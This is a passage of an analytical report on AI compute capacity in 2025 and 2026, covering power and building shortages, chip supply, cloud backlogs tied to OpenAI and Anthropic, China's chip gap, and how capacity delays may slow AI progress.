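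Mississippi approved 41 permanent turbines in March 2026, with a total capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts. At least 27 were under construction in July. Court documents give early 2027 as the completion date, according to Our Tupelo, but the Southern Environmental Law Center has appealed against the permit.

The permanent plant will be too small for SpaceX's plans. The existing accelerators need about 1.3 gigawatts at peak, which is already more than the plant can generate. The 1.5 gigawatts of computing due in February 2027 would need about 2.1 gigawatts. The temporary turbines can cover the difference only until July.

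After that, SpaceX will need another power source or have to run fewer chips. It has ordered five large turbines, totalling 1.9 gigawatts, from the South Korean manufacturer Doosan. These would also need permits if SpaceX installed them at Southaven. In May 2025, the Memphis utility was studying a grid supply of 260 megawatts to 1.1 gigawatts, but xAI had not submitted a final request.

### Why others may struggle to copy it

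SpaceX has already taken many of the turbines that another company might rent. Its orders for about 1.1 gigawatts make up 67 percent of the order book of Solaris Energy Infrastructure, its main rental partner. In April 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy mobile turbines and related equipment for about $2 billion, and it has signed a further $925 million of turbine purchases running until 2029. Buyers of new turbines also have to order years ahead, as Chevron did.

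A company that finds turbines may not be able to run them as quickly as xAI did. The federal rule and Brown's decision make it risky to rely on the exemption for trailers, even in a state whose regulator accepts it. Applying for a permit first takes longer and gives opponents time to organise. More than 300 people attended Mississippi's hearing on the permanent plant, and every speaker opposed it.

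Some governments are also restricting data centres themselves. New York's governor ordered a pause on large new ones in July 2026, and the Memphis City Council gave initial approval to a pause in August. At least 15 states have considered similar measures, although about half the proposals have failed.

By contrast, the White House asked AI companies in March to pledge to "build, bring, or buy" the power they need, and xAI signed. The pledge is voluntary and has no means of enforcement.

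Cleanview says xAI inspired many other companies to generate their own power. Among the large cloud companies, Oracle has gone furthest, with 360 megawatts of gas turbines at Abilene and 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells planned in New Mexico. Microsoft will buy electricity from Chevron's turbines.

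## What the cases share, and whether buildings or chips set the limit in 2026

Only two of the seven cases include documented idle accelerators, and the missing input varied from case to case.

| Case | What was scarce | Who was responsible | Length of delay | Idle accelerators documented? | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Powered shells, then neocloud capacity | Microsoft, which had paused construction, and its suppliers | Shortage since at least January 2025, no end date | Yes, but no number | Strong on the shortage, weak on idle chips |
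| Amazon | Power, then large blocks of capacity | Unclear, as demand outgrew Amazon's plans | Most of 2027 already sold | No | Fair, mainly executives' statements |
| Google | Computing capacity in general | Not disclosed | At least through 2026 | No | Strong on the shortage, weak on its cause |
| Oracle | Labour, materials, gas or grid equipment, depending on the site | Developers, suppliers and regulators | Two to five months for two Abilene buildings, about a year reported elsewhere | No | Strong at Abilene, disputed elsewhere |
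| CoreWeave | Finished buildings | Core Scientific, its landlord | Several months | Yes, within $2.8 billion of waiting equipment | Strong |
| Santa Clara | Grid capacity | The city's utility and the wider grid | Years, probably until at least 2028 | No, the buildings were empty | Strong on the grid, weak on the buildings' current state |
| Memphis | Grid power | The local utility's lead time | xAI avoided a wait of years by using turbines | No | Strong |

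Power and buildings are separate shortages, though executives often mention them together. Gas turbines might have helped in Santa Clara, but they would not have helped in Denton, which already had a power supply.

Often one company promised the capacity and another caused the delay. CoreWeave had to answer to its customers for Core Scientific's building work, and Digital Realty cannot speed up a utility's transmission line. xAI moved fastest partly because it controlled the chips, the buildings and, with its own turbines, the power.

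Most of these cases became news when a building or its power supply ran late, so they are a poor sample for judging whether chips are scarce. A chip shortage is harder to see because a company that can't get enough chips may sign fewer contracts or start its next building later.

### Chips shipped and power added in 2025

If the chips shipped in a year need much more power than the capacity data centres added that year, some chips are probably sitting unused. The best public shipment data come from Epoch AI and cover most of 2025.

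Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei shipped each quarter and lists each model's rated power, which is roughly the most it can draw continuously. Multiplying the two gives 1.7 gigawatts for the first quarter of 2025, 1.7 for the second and 2.1 for the third. The fourth-quarter data are incomplete because Nvidia's and Google's stop in October or early November and AMD's are missing. The fourth-quarter total would be about 2.2 gigawatts if Nvidia and Google kept shipping at the same pace and AMD matched its previous quarter, or 2.6 if the total grew as fast as it had in the third quarter. Chips shipped in 2025 therefore had a combined rated power of about 8 gigawatts, twice as much as in 2024.

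Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts a site's total power at roughly twice the rated power of its chips. Epoch AI uses a multiple of 2.5 instead when it estimates that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts.

Most estimates for a single chip in a single quarter could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. Errors for different chips should partly cancel out, so the table below assumes an error of 25 percent either way in the year's total. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped three million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025. The model in Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives 2.54 million, about 15 percent fewer, so the 25 percent range seems reasonable.

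| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated power of chips shipped in 2025 | 6 GW | 8 GW | 10 GW |
| Site power for each watt of chip power | 2 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| Site power needed | 12 GW | 18 GW | 25 GW |

There appears to be no matching public count of all the data centre power capacity that opened in 2025. Five companies have disclosed enough for a partial estimate, although most of their figures cover a slightly later period.

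| Company | Period | Power added |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2025 | 3.9 GW |
| Microsoft | A year at the pace of the June 2026 quarter | About 4 GW |
| Oracle | June 2025 to May 2026 | About 1.2 GW |
| CoreWeave | July 2025 to June 2026 | About 1 GW |
| SpaceX | July 2025 to June 2026 | About 1 GW |
| Total | | About 11 GW |

Some of these figures probably include only the power available to computing equipment, so total site power may be nearer 12 gigawatts. The combined figure may also include some buildings twice, because CoreWeave rents capacity to Microsoft.

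The rest of the world would have had to open another 6 gigawatts to house every chip in the central estimate. That is plausible for a group that includes Google, Meta, the smaller cloud companies, governments and China. But Amazon and Microsoft also run ordinary servers in their buildings. If those took a third of the two companies' new power, everyone else would have needed to open almost 9 gigawatts.

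The error range is too wide to show whether chips were piling up. At the low end, the five companies could have housed every AI chip shipped in 2025 themselves. At the high end, other companies would have had to open 13 gigawatts of data centre capacity.

Even perfect data would show more chips shipped than installed, because shipments are growing. Suppose every chip takes three months from shipment to first use. The chips first used in 2025 would then be those shipped between October 2024 and September 2025, with a rated power of 6.8 gigawatts, compared with 8 gigawatts for those shipped in 2025. The difference would be almost 3 gigawatts of site power, even if no building were late.

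The comparison is more useful for a single company. Epoch AI estimates that two million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips shipped in 2025, which would need 2 to 2.5 gigawatts of site power. Amazon added 3.9 gigawatts that year. That was enough for all the Trainium2 chips, with at least 1.4 gigawatts left for Nvidia GPUs and ordinary servers, assuming the new power was ready when the chips arrived. Epoch AI is least confident in its Trainium estimates, but Amazon's count of "more than 1.4 million" would leave more power to spare.

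### Claims about warehoused chips

Critics such as Zitron (2026), in *The AI Demand Bubble*, think the demand for AI is a bubble. A large stock of unused GPUs in customers' storage would support that view, because Nvidia's sales would then overstate how much computing anyone was using.

On Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call, its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that cloud companies were sold out and that customers were fully using their installed GPUs, including older generations. Her statement doesn't cover chips that customers had received but not yet installed, the kind Nadella and CoreWeave described. Epoch AI's shipment data don't separate out those chips either, because they count all delivered chips, whether or not they are online.

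CoreWeave has the best-documented stock of waiting equipment. Its $2.8 billion would have bought at most 50,000 to 70,000 accelerators, or 5 to 7 percent of the roughly one million GPUs Nvidia shipped that quarter. Microsoft's stock could have been larger, because even an ordinary one-month wait would have left about $5.8 billion of its hardware idle.

A stockpile large enough to matter across the industry would be expensive. At Epoch AI's estimated prices, a quarter of the GPUs Nvidia shipped in the first nine months of 2025 cost about $26 billion. The largest cloud companies could afford to store that many for a few months, and their accounts would probably not reveal it, but they would have little reason to store them for long. Rents for older GPUs rose sharply in 2026, so an owner could have installed spare chips in someone else's building and rented them out, if anyone had powered space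 to offer.

Idle accelerators are therefore real, but there is no good evidence that they make up a large share of all shipments.

### Power, buildings and chips in 2026

Alderson argues in *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?* that power will determine how quickly new chips come online, because a million wafers of Blackwell-class chips would need gigawatts of new supply. Alderson also says the liquid cooling in Nvidia's GB200 systems has caused delays, with widespread reports of overheating and leaks. A cooling fault can leave a chip idle even in a finished building with enough electricity.

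Much of the evidence from 2026 suggests that buildings and power set the limit. Microsoft still blamed late third-party capacity in October, and Oracle was waiting for a gas pipeline. Only 1.4 percent of data centre capacity in the main US markets was vacant in the first half of the year. If chips alone had set the limit, powered halls would probably have stood empty. The vacancy rate is imperfect evidence, because leased halls that are still unfilled don't normally count as vacant.

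TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most leading accelerators, told investors in January 2026 that cloud companies had planned their electricity supply years earlier and now considered TSMC's chips, rather than power, the constraint. Customers who want TSMC to build more factories have a reason to say this, but other evidence also suggests that chips are the limit. *Amazon 3Q26 earnings call* (Chen, 2026) links TSMC's capacity to Amazon's plan to sell its Trainium chips outside its own cloud. Amazon may be planning this because larger orders would give it a stronger claim on TSMC's production.

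Components were also in short supply. EconoTimes reports that Intel could not fill every order in the September 2026 quarter because it lacked memory, advanced packaging substrates (the small boards that connect a chip to the rest of a server) and other parts. Intel mainly makes ordinary processors, but accelerators need memory and substrates too. EconoTimes also reports that Nvidia aims to have 2.5 times its current substrate capacity within three years, which is growth of about 36 percent a year. By comparison, the rated power of the industry's AI chip shipments doubled between 2024 and 2025.

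Memory is a particular problem because each new generation of accelerators uses more of it. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes, and the H200, an updated version, has 141. The B300 has about 100 gigabytes more than the B200 it replaced. So a memory maker could increase its output by half and still supply enough memory for fewer accelerators than before.

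Prices can help distinguish a chip shortage from a building shortage. The rent for a running accelerator covers the chip, the building and the electricity, so a shortage of any of them can raise it. The price of an uninstalled chip should rise only if the chip or its components are scarce. In Epoch AI's model, the average price of Nvidia's H100 and H200 fell from about $30,700 in 2023, when there was reportedly a widespread shortage, to $25,600 in 2025. Some of that decline is normal for an ageing product, but it is also consistent with chips becoming easier to get and buildings harder.

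By 2026, GPU and memory prices were both rising. CoreWeave's management reported that prices for older GPUs rose by 30 to 50 percent in a single quarter, and Amazon added $20 billion to its spending plan because of higher memory prices. Construction delays can't easily explain the rise in memory prices, because they would have reduced server orders if they had any effect.

The evidence suggests that both buildings and chips were scarce in 2026, at different places and times. A late building limited how many accelerators Microsoft could switch on in a given quarter, while TSMC and the memory makers limited how many Microsoft and its rivals could order for later quarters. The best-documented delays of 2025 and 2026 involve buildings and power, so these were probably the more common immediate limit for American cloud companies, though this is tentative because chip shortages leave less evidence.

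When a company is close to both limits, the tighter one can also hide the other. Suppose a company has powered space for 100,000 accelerators and can obtain 105,000. Its executives will say they are short of buildings. If the company then opens another hall for 20,000, it will have space for 120,000 and its executives will say they are short of chips, although the chip supply hasn't changed.

Some observers see money as a third limit. Second Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026) argues that the hardest step is paying for the wait between signing a contract and handing over the capacity. Epoch AI disagrees, at least for now. It identified nearly $50 billion of debt for a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when the company's annualised revenue was below $9 billion. About $35 billion of the debt paid for Google's TPU systems, and separate loans supported five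 data centres from the developer Fluidstack. Lenders evidently lent against future growth. But because different loans pay for the chips and the buildings, either can be ready well before the other.

### How much depends on OpenAI and Anthropic

Both shortages depend on a few customers continuing to buy. The four largest cloud backlogs, those of Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google, totalled about $1.2 trillion in autumn 2025, based on figures from S&P Global (2025). A year later they had reached about $2.5 trillion, much of it from OpenAI and Anthropic.

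Anthropic's share is easier to measure because the company had to disclose its obligations before going public. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum amounts in the company's amended filing with US regulators.

| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Main exit terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | Google's uncorrected material breach |
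| Amazon | $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | Amazon's uncorrected material breach |
| Microsoft | $44.9bn | November 2026 to June 2033 | Microsoft's breach, or capacity it has not delivered |

Anthropic owes these amounts even if it doesn't use the computers. If it spends less than the minimum at Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. Late buildings are especially costly for Microsoft, because its contract lets Anthropic cancel any undelivered block of capacity. The contract began in November 2026, just after Hood told investors that some third-party capacity was late.

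OpenAI has no comparable public filing, so its share is less certain. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), an unofficial list of computing contracts, puts the two companies' contracts with Amazon at $248 billion. The table below combines that figure with Anthropic's minimums, OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to Microsoft and its roughly $300 billion agreement with Oracle. The higher figure for Google includes extra TPU computing for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic estimates at $125 billion to $150 billion but leaves out of its table of obligations.

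| Supplier | Latest backlog | OpenAI and Anthropic contracts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $678bn | $295bn | 43% |
| Oracle | $664bn | $300bn | 45% |
| Amazon | $578bn | $248bn | 43% |
| Google | About $562bn | $121bn–$271bn | 22%–48% |
| Total | About $2,480bn | $964bn–$1,114bn | 39%–45% |

These shares may be too high, because they count the contracts at full value even though the suppliers have already delivered some of the work. They may also be too low if the two companies have signed contracts they haven't announced. Parekh, in *AI*, relays a report that puts the share at over half of a combined backlog of $2 trillion. A range of roughly two-fifths to half seems reasonable.

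Evans (2026), in *Hyperscaler Backlog Soars to $2.33 Trillion*, dismisses fears of a bubble and says that each of the four companies has a broad and diverse set of customers. This claim has some support, since Microsoft's backlog still grew by 25 percent when Hood excluded OpenAI, according to the investor Tunguz. But by Tunguz's estimate, OpenAI also accounted for about $220 billion of the roughly $310 billion that Microsoft added in a year, so the backlog's growth still depended heavily on one customer.

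Some of the contracts are firmer than others. AIStockWire lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable. Most of OpenAI's commitments have no public cancellation terms, so outsiders can't tell how much of Oracle's or Microsoft's backlog would remain if OpenAI needed less computing than it expected.

The value of a firm contract also depends on the customer's ability to pay. Anthropic's total purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, reached $900.9 billion in November 2026, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Its revenue in the September quarter was $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate, so the next year's payments would take all of its revenue if revenue stopped growing. Anthropic also had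 about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments to draw on at the end of September.

Anthropic's own customers have promised much less. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that the company had only about $10.8 billion of RPO in June 2026 and that many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. The cloud companies' long backlogs therefore depend partly on customers who have not committed to keep buying. To reduce the mismatch, Anthropic is offering discounts to businesses that sign for several years.

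Some suppliers may find it equally hard to deliver what they have agreed to supply. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compared the AI laboratories' largest commitments with their suppliers' annual revenue. The commitment to Oracle was 9.9 times Oracle's revenue, and the commitment to Nscale was 3,133 times Nscale's. Nscale would have to become a completely different company to deliver that much, and Microsoft has already cancelled one of its projects over access to electricity.

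The two laboratories' share of backlogs differs from their share of the computing in use today. Epoch AI finds that most AI computing probably doesn't go to the leading laboratories. OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts mainly reserve capacity that cloud companies have yet to build. If either laboratory ran into trouble, many of the machines now running would still have other users, but the cloud companies would need far fewer of the buildings, transformers and chips they have planned for 2028 and beyond.

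### China's opposite shortage

China has plenty of electricity but too few advanced chips. US export controls restrict its access to Nvidia's best accelerators, and Huawei, its leading domestic supplier, makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest. It had 170 megawatts of electrical power for computing in August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 18 percent of Colossus 2's power, but Horinger has only about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Epoch AI measures capacity by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same rated speed, which is about 81,000 for Horinger. The figure for Colossus 2 is about 1.1 million if its 440,000 accelerators match Nvidia's B200.

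Huawei's chips therefore do about 40 percent as much computing per watt. To match Colossus 2 with Huawei's chips, Horinger would need about 2.3 gigawatts of electrical power for computing instead of 946 megawatts. A country with abundant electricity can accept that inefficiency, but Horinger would also need nearly 14 times as many chips as it has now.

Horinger has grown slowly. Workers began clearing land in October 2023, and the site took 34 months to reach 170 megawatts, while Colossus 2 passed 900 megawatts in under 16 months. One building at Horinger was almost complete in February 2025 but did not start running until May 2026, and it lacked cooling towers for part of that time. Huawei may have had no reason to hurry because it was short of chips, or the cooling equipment may have been late, but satellite images can't show which.

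Empty rack space is better evidence of a chip shortage. Epoch AI uses a reported occupancy rate of about 76 percent for the wider Horinger district, so about a quarter of the rack space there was empty. Some of it may be meant for future growth, but a district with that much empty space doesn't have the problem Nadella described.

Memory is Huawei's main constraint. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026. It expects the gap to narrow to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese production grows, and the slower speed of Huawei's chips to matter more by then. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply that year, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

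The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, expects China's chip shortage to get worse because demand is growing quickly. It also says Huawei would still produce less than half of Nvidia's output if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027. That seems too pessimistic. In Epoch AI's shipment data, Huawei's chips already had nearly 6 percent of the computing capacity of Nvidia's in the third quarter of 2025, so a hundredfold increase would take Huawei far past Nvidia's output in that quarter. The estimates for Huawei are rough, but the uncertainty is too small to explain the difference.

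Imports could ease China's shortage much faster than domestic production. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. At Epoch AI's multiple of 2 to 2.5, running them would take 4 to 5 gigawatts, about 25 to 30 times the electrical power for computing at Horinger. China would then need to open data centres on the scale that American companies are struggling to reach.

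## How capacity delays affect AI progress and use

AI laboratories use accelerators to train new models, run the research experiments behind them, and answer users' requests. A laboratory whose data centre opens late has to decide which of these to cut. The delay may slow AI progress or only limit how much people can use existing models.

### How laboratories divide their computing

The final training run, which produces the model a company releases, takes a small share of the company's spending on computing for research and development (R&D). *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that share for three companies.

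| Company | Period | R&D computing | Final training runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5bn | 9.6% | 90.4% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141m | 22.6% | 77.4% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216m | 12.3% | 87.7% |

"Everything else" includes experiments at various scales, generating synthetic training data, and models the companies never released. The table shows shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation, because experiments lose more chip time to failed jobs, debugging and waiting.

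Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on R&D and less than a third on serving customers, according to its stock market filing (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). If final training runs took a tenth of Anthropic's R&D computing, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, roughly 30% of its computing would go to serving customers, 7% to final training runs and 63% to other R&D.

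Anthropic can move much of its computing between developing models, internal work and serving customers. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, has described software that lets the company switch chips between these uses, according to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. But laboratories also sell their models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the laboratories may not control that capacity well enough to use it for research. A delay to a data centre meant for those cloud customers would hurt users without directly slowing the laboratories' experiments.

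### What laboratories cut first

Most documented cuts have affected users. In February 2025 Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was out of GPUs, so only its highest-paying subscribers would get the new GPT-4.5 model at first. A month later OpenAI limited image generation in ChatGPT because of heavy demand, and Altman warned that capacity problems would delay new releases. In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits for paying subscribers, some of whom had been running its coding tool around the clock. It expected the limits to affect fewer than 5 percent of subscribers.

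The shortage continued in 2026. AI Productivity's *Anthropic CEO* reports that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth but grew at an annualised rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, and links this to the capacity problems that Claude users had noticed. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record spending was not buying enough computing to meet demand. Google and Microsoft worsened the shortage for cloud customers by serving their own AI work first.

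Price rises are harder to find, partly because running a language model at a given level of performance keeps getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the cost has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level of performance. A laboratory can therefore ration access to its newest model while its older ones get cheaper.

Laboratories have a strong reason to protect computing capacity for research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's main plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if this plan fails. However, customers' payments help fund the next data centres, so a laboratory cannot cut their service indefinitely.

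Research is probably less well protected from computing shortages than the public record suggests, because users notice a usage limit immediately while a cancelled experiment usually stays secret. Research was evidently short of computing power too, since one Anthropic researcher, quoted in Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written article, said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

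### What a delay does to the total

Suppose a company's computing grows by a factor *g* each year, and every new site opens *d* years late. On any date the company has the computing it should have had *d* years earlier:

*computing with the delay = g^(−d) × computing without it*

If a company's computing capacity triples every year (*g* = 3) and is delayed by six months (*d* = 0.5), the company has 3^(−0.5), or 58 percent, of the capacity it would have had without the delay. Its capacity still grows at the same rate.

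The same delay hurts a faster-growing company more. The table uses three growth rates from Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The first is for the world's AI computing capacity, and the other two are for spending, a rough stand-in for computing.

| Growth per year | 3 months late | 6 months late | 12 months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 times (world capacity) | 79% | 62% | 38% |
| 3 times (OpenAI's spending) | 76% | 58% | 33% |
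| 4 times (Anthropic's spending) | 71% | 50% | 25% |

These figures are based on every site being late. If only a fifth of new capacity opens six months late and the rest opens on time, a company that triples its computing each year has 92 percent of what it planned, which puts it about a month behind.

Even that small shortfall can be painful for users. The next table applies it, and the full six-month delay, to the rough 30–7–63 split.

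| Computing available | How the laboratory responds | Users | Final training | Other research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No shortage | 30 | 7 | 63 |
| 92 | Protects all R&D | 22 | 7 | 63 |
| 58 | Cuts everything equally | 17 | 4 | 37 |
| 58 | Protects users and final training | 30 | 7 | 21 |

An 8 percent shortage becomes a 27 percent cut for users if the laboratory protects its R&D. With only 58 units, the laboratory would be 12 units short of its research plan even if it cut off every user. It could easily keep the final training run at full size in either case, so releasing a new model on time doesn't prove that it had enough computing capacity.

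A delay lowers growth while it is getting longer. If the average delay rises from zero to six months over one year, a company that would have tripled its computing capacity ends that year with only 1.7 times what it started with. If the delay then stays at six months, the company's capacity goes back to tripling each year.

The average wait for grid power in the United States grew by two and a half to three years between 2022 and 2026. If companies had kept requesting power as late as before and waited for it, capacity growth would have slowed from tripling each year to between 1.3 and 1.5 times a year. World capacity grew by 2.6 times in the latest year, so companies must have avoided most of the extra wait by ordering earlier, choosing different sites or generating their own power.

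A limit on how much new capacity can open each year is more serious than a constant delay. The example below starts with 10 units of computing and compares a six-month delay with a limit of 20 new units a year.

| Year | No constraint | Six months late | At most 20 new units a year | Growth under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 10 | |
| 1 | 30 | 17 | 30 | 3.0 times |
| 2 | 90 | 52 | 50 | 1.7 times |
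| 3 | 270 | 156 | 70 | 1.4 times |
| 4 | 810 | 468 | 90 | 1.3 times |

The delayed company is worse off at first, but by year 4 it has five times as much computing as the one with limited additions. A late building, as at Denton, causes a delay, while a transformer factory or chip plant running at full output limits how much computing can be added.

The limit on how much capacity can be added each year rises as suppliers expand, and total capacity eventually grows at the same rate as that limit. If annual additions of accelerators could grow by only 36 percent a year, the rate at which Nvidia plans to expand its substrate capacity, the number of accelerators in use would eventually grow at that rate too. Total computing power would grow faster because newer chips are more powerful.

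### Forecasts that link computing to capability

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their ability by "time horizon". A model's time horizon is how long a software task takes a skilled person when the model succeeds at tasks of that length in 50% of attempts. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate what would happen to this trend if computing grew more slowly. Their model assumes that a model's time horizon depends on training computing multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. It also assumes that algorithms improve at a rate set by the computing available for experiments, and that new ideas may get harder to find. Because time horizons and computing both grew at steady rates in the past, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional:

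*future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future computing growth ÷ past computing growth)*

The formula uses logarithmic growth rates, so halving a growth rate of threefold a year gives about 1.7-fold. Time horizons would then double every 14 months instead of every seven.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families of language models. Models within each family use nearly the same algorithms but were trained with different amounts of computing power. Time horizon rose roughly linearly with training computing power on a logarithmic scale. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within families, and 95 percent after an adjustment for how efficiently developers had divided computing power between model size and data. At the estimated slope, doubling the computing power used for training lengthens the time horizon by about 37 percent.

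The test supports the model only weakly because it covers two families and the line flattens somewhat for the largest models.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. In the forecast, AI reaches a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. If the AI model has to succeed 80 percent of the time, it reaches the same milestone seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them takes place after the slowdown. In a version of the forecast with diminishing returns to computing, a one-week time horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

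Whitfill and colleagues found similar results when they added human researchers to the model. Halving the growth of computing then reduced the growth of time horizons by about 45 percent instead of 50.

The slowdown in this forecast has not started yet. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. But the link between growth in computing and growth in time horizons already looks weaker than the model assumes. METR's later measurements suggest that the time horizons of recent models have doubled about every 3.5 months, twice the earlier pace. To explain this, computing would have had to grow about ninefold a year instead of threefold, and neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's spending has grown that fast.

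Some of the apparent speed-up could come from METR's choice of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the time horizon measure, predicted that limits on computing would slow progress somewhat and that AI would automate much of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours. The evidence from 2026 fits the second prediction better than the first.

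Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) examined how electricity, chip manufacturing, data and the time signals take to travel between chips could limit the size of training runs. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030, with electricity and chips as the tightest limits.

The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. Companies rarely publish these figures, so the lack of a larger known run isn't evidence of a slowdown. Colossus 2, with computing power equal to about 1.1 million H100s, could complete a run three to seven times the size of Grok 4's in 100 days if its chips ran at 15 to 35 percent of their rated speed.

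Meeting the 2030 forecast would take a training run 60 to 140 times larger than that. The computing power used for training has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that pace the gap would close during 2029, so the forecast is still plausible. But it depends on better technology as well as more buildings. Even at the higher efficiency, Colossus 2's chips would need nearly 60 gigawatts to complete the run in 100 days.

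Older forecasts relied even more on computing power. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which estimated the computing power needed to train a system comparable to the human brain, adjusted for better algorithms, and arrived at a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence. Later models, including Epoch AI's GATE, included AI automating its own research, which makes the forecast date earlier. It is too early to check the 2050 date, but leaving out AI's help with research now looks like a serious mistake.

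These models also help to estimate how far a late data centre sets back capability. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved by about 3.5 times a year. If hardware also triples each year, the combined gain is about 10.5 times a year. A six-month hardware delay that affects only training would then set capability back by a little under three months. If the delay also holds up the experiments that improve algorithms, the setback would be the full six months.

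The 3.5 figure is very uncertain, with a 95 percent range of about 2 to 37 times a year. At the top of that range, a delay that affected only training would set progress back by about six weeks.

### Faster progress during the shortage

AI progress appears to have sped up in the year after Nadella said Microsoft had chips it couldn't plug in. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a central estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR studied the company from August to October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees.

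Scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). This main estimate used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

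Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said this may be because Anthropic's scores before October 2025 were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's unreleased models make the acceleration in AI progress much easier to see, whereas someone looking only at released models could see a single jump in 2026 followed by the old rate of progress.

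Epoch AI's own index also rose quickly. Its November newsletter gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous record. The best score had been rising about 14 points a year since September 2024, so this gain equals about four months of progress at that pace. Epoch AI reported that in tests on real work at the company, neither Fable 5.2 nor the other leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard it expects of an employee. Benchmarks may therefore overstate how much practical ability improved.

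An earlier acceleration came with reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. Epoch AI found that these models improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of four measures, but found no acceleration on the fourth.

METR's evidence is the most relevant here because it covers the year of the shortage and includes unreleased models. But it is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The direction of the change is more certain than its size. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR took no payment for the work, though it accepts free use of AI models from the companies it studies.

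### Where the extra speed came from

Computing capacity kept growing despite the shortage. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the September 2026 quarter, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Demand grew faster, so a company could have several times as much capacity as a year earlier and still not have enough.

Leading laboratories also took a larger share of the world's computing capacity. OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of it at the end of 2025, up from a smaller share a year earlier, according to Epoch AI. If the laboratories together started at 40 percent, and their capacity grew 3.5 times a year while the world's grew 2.6 times, they would need all of it in about three years. After that, their capacity could grow only as fast as the world's.

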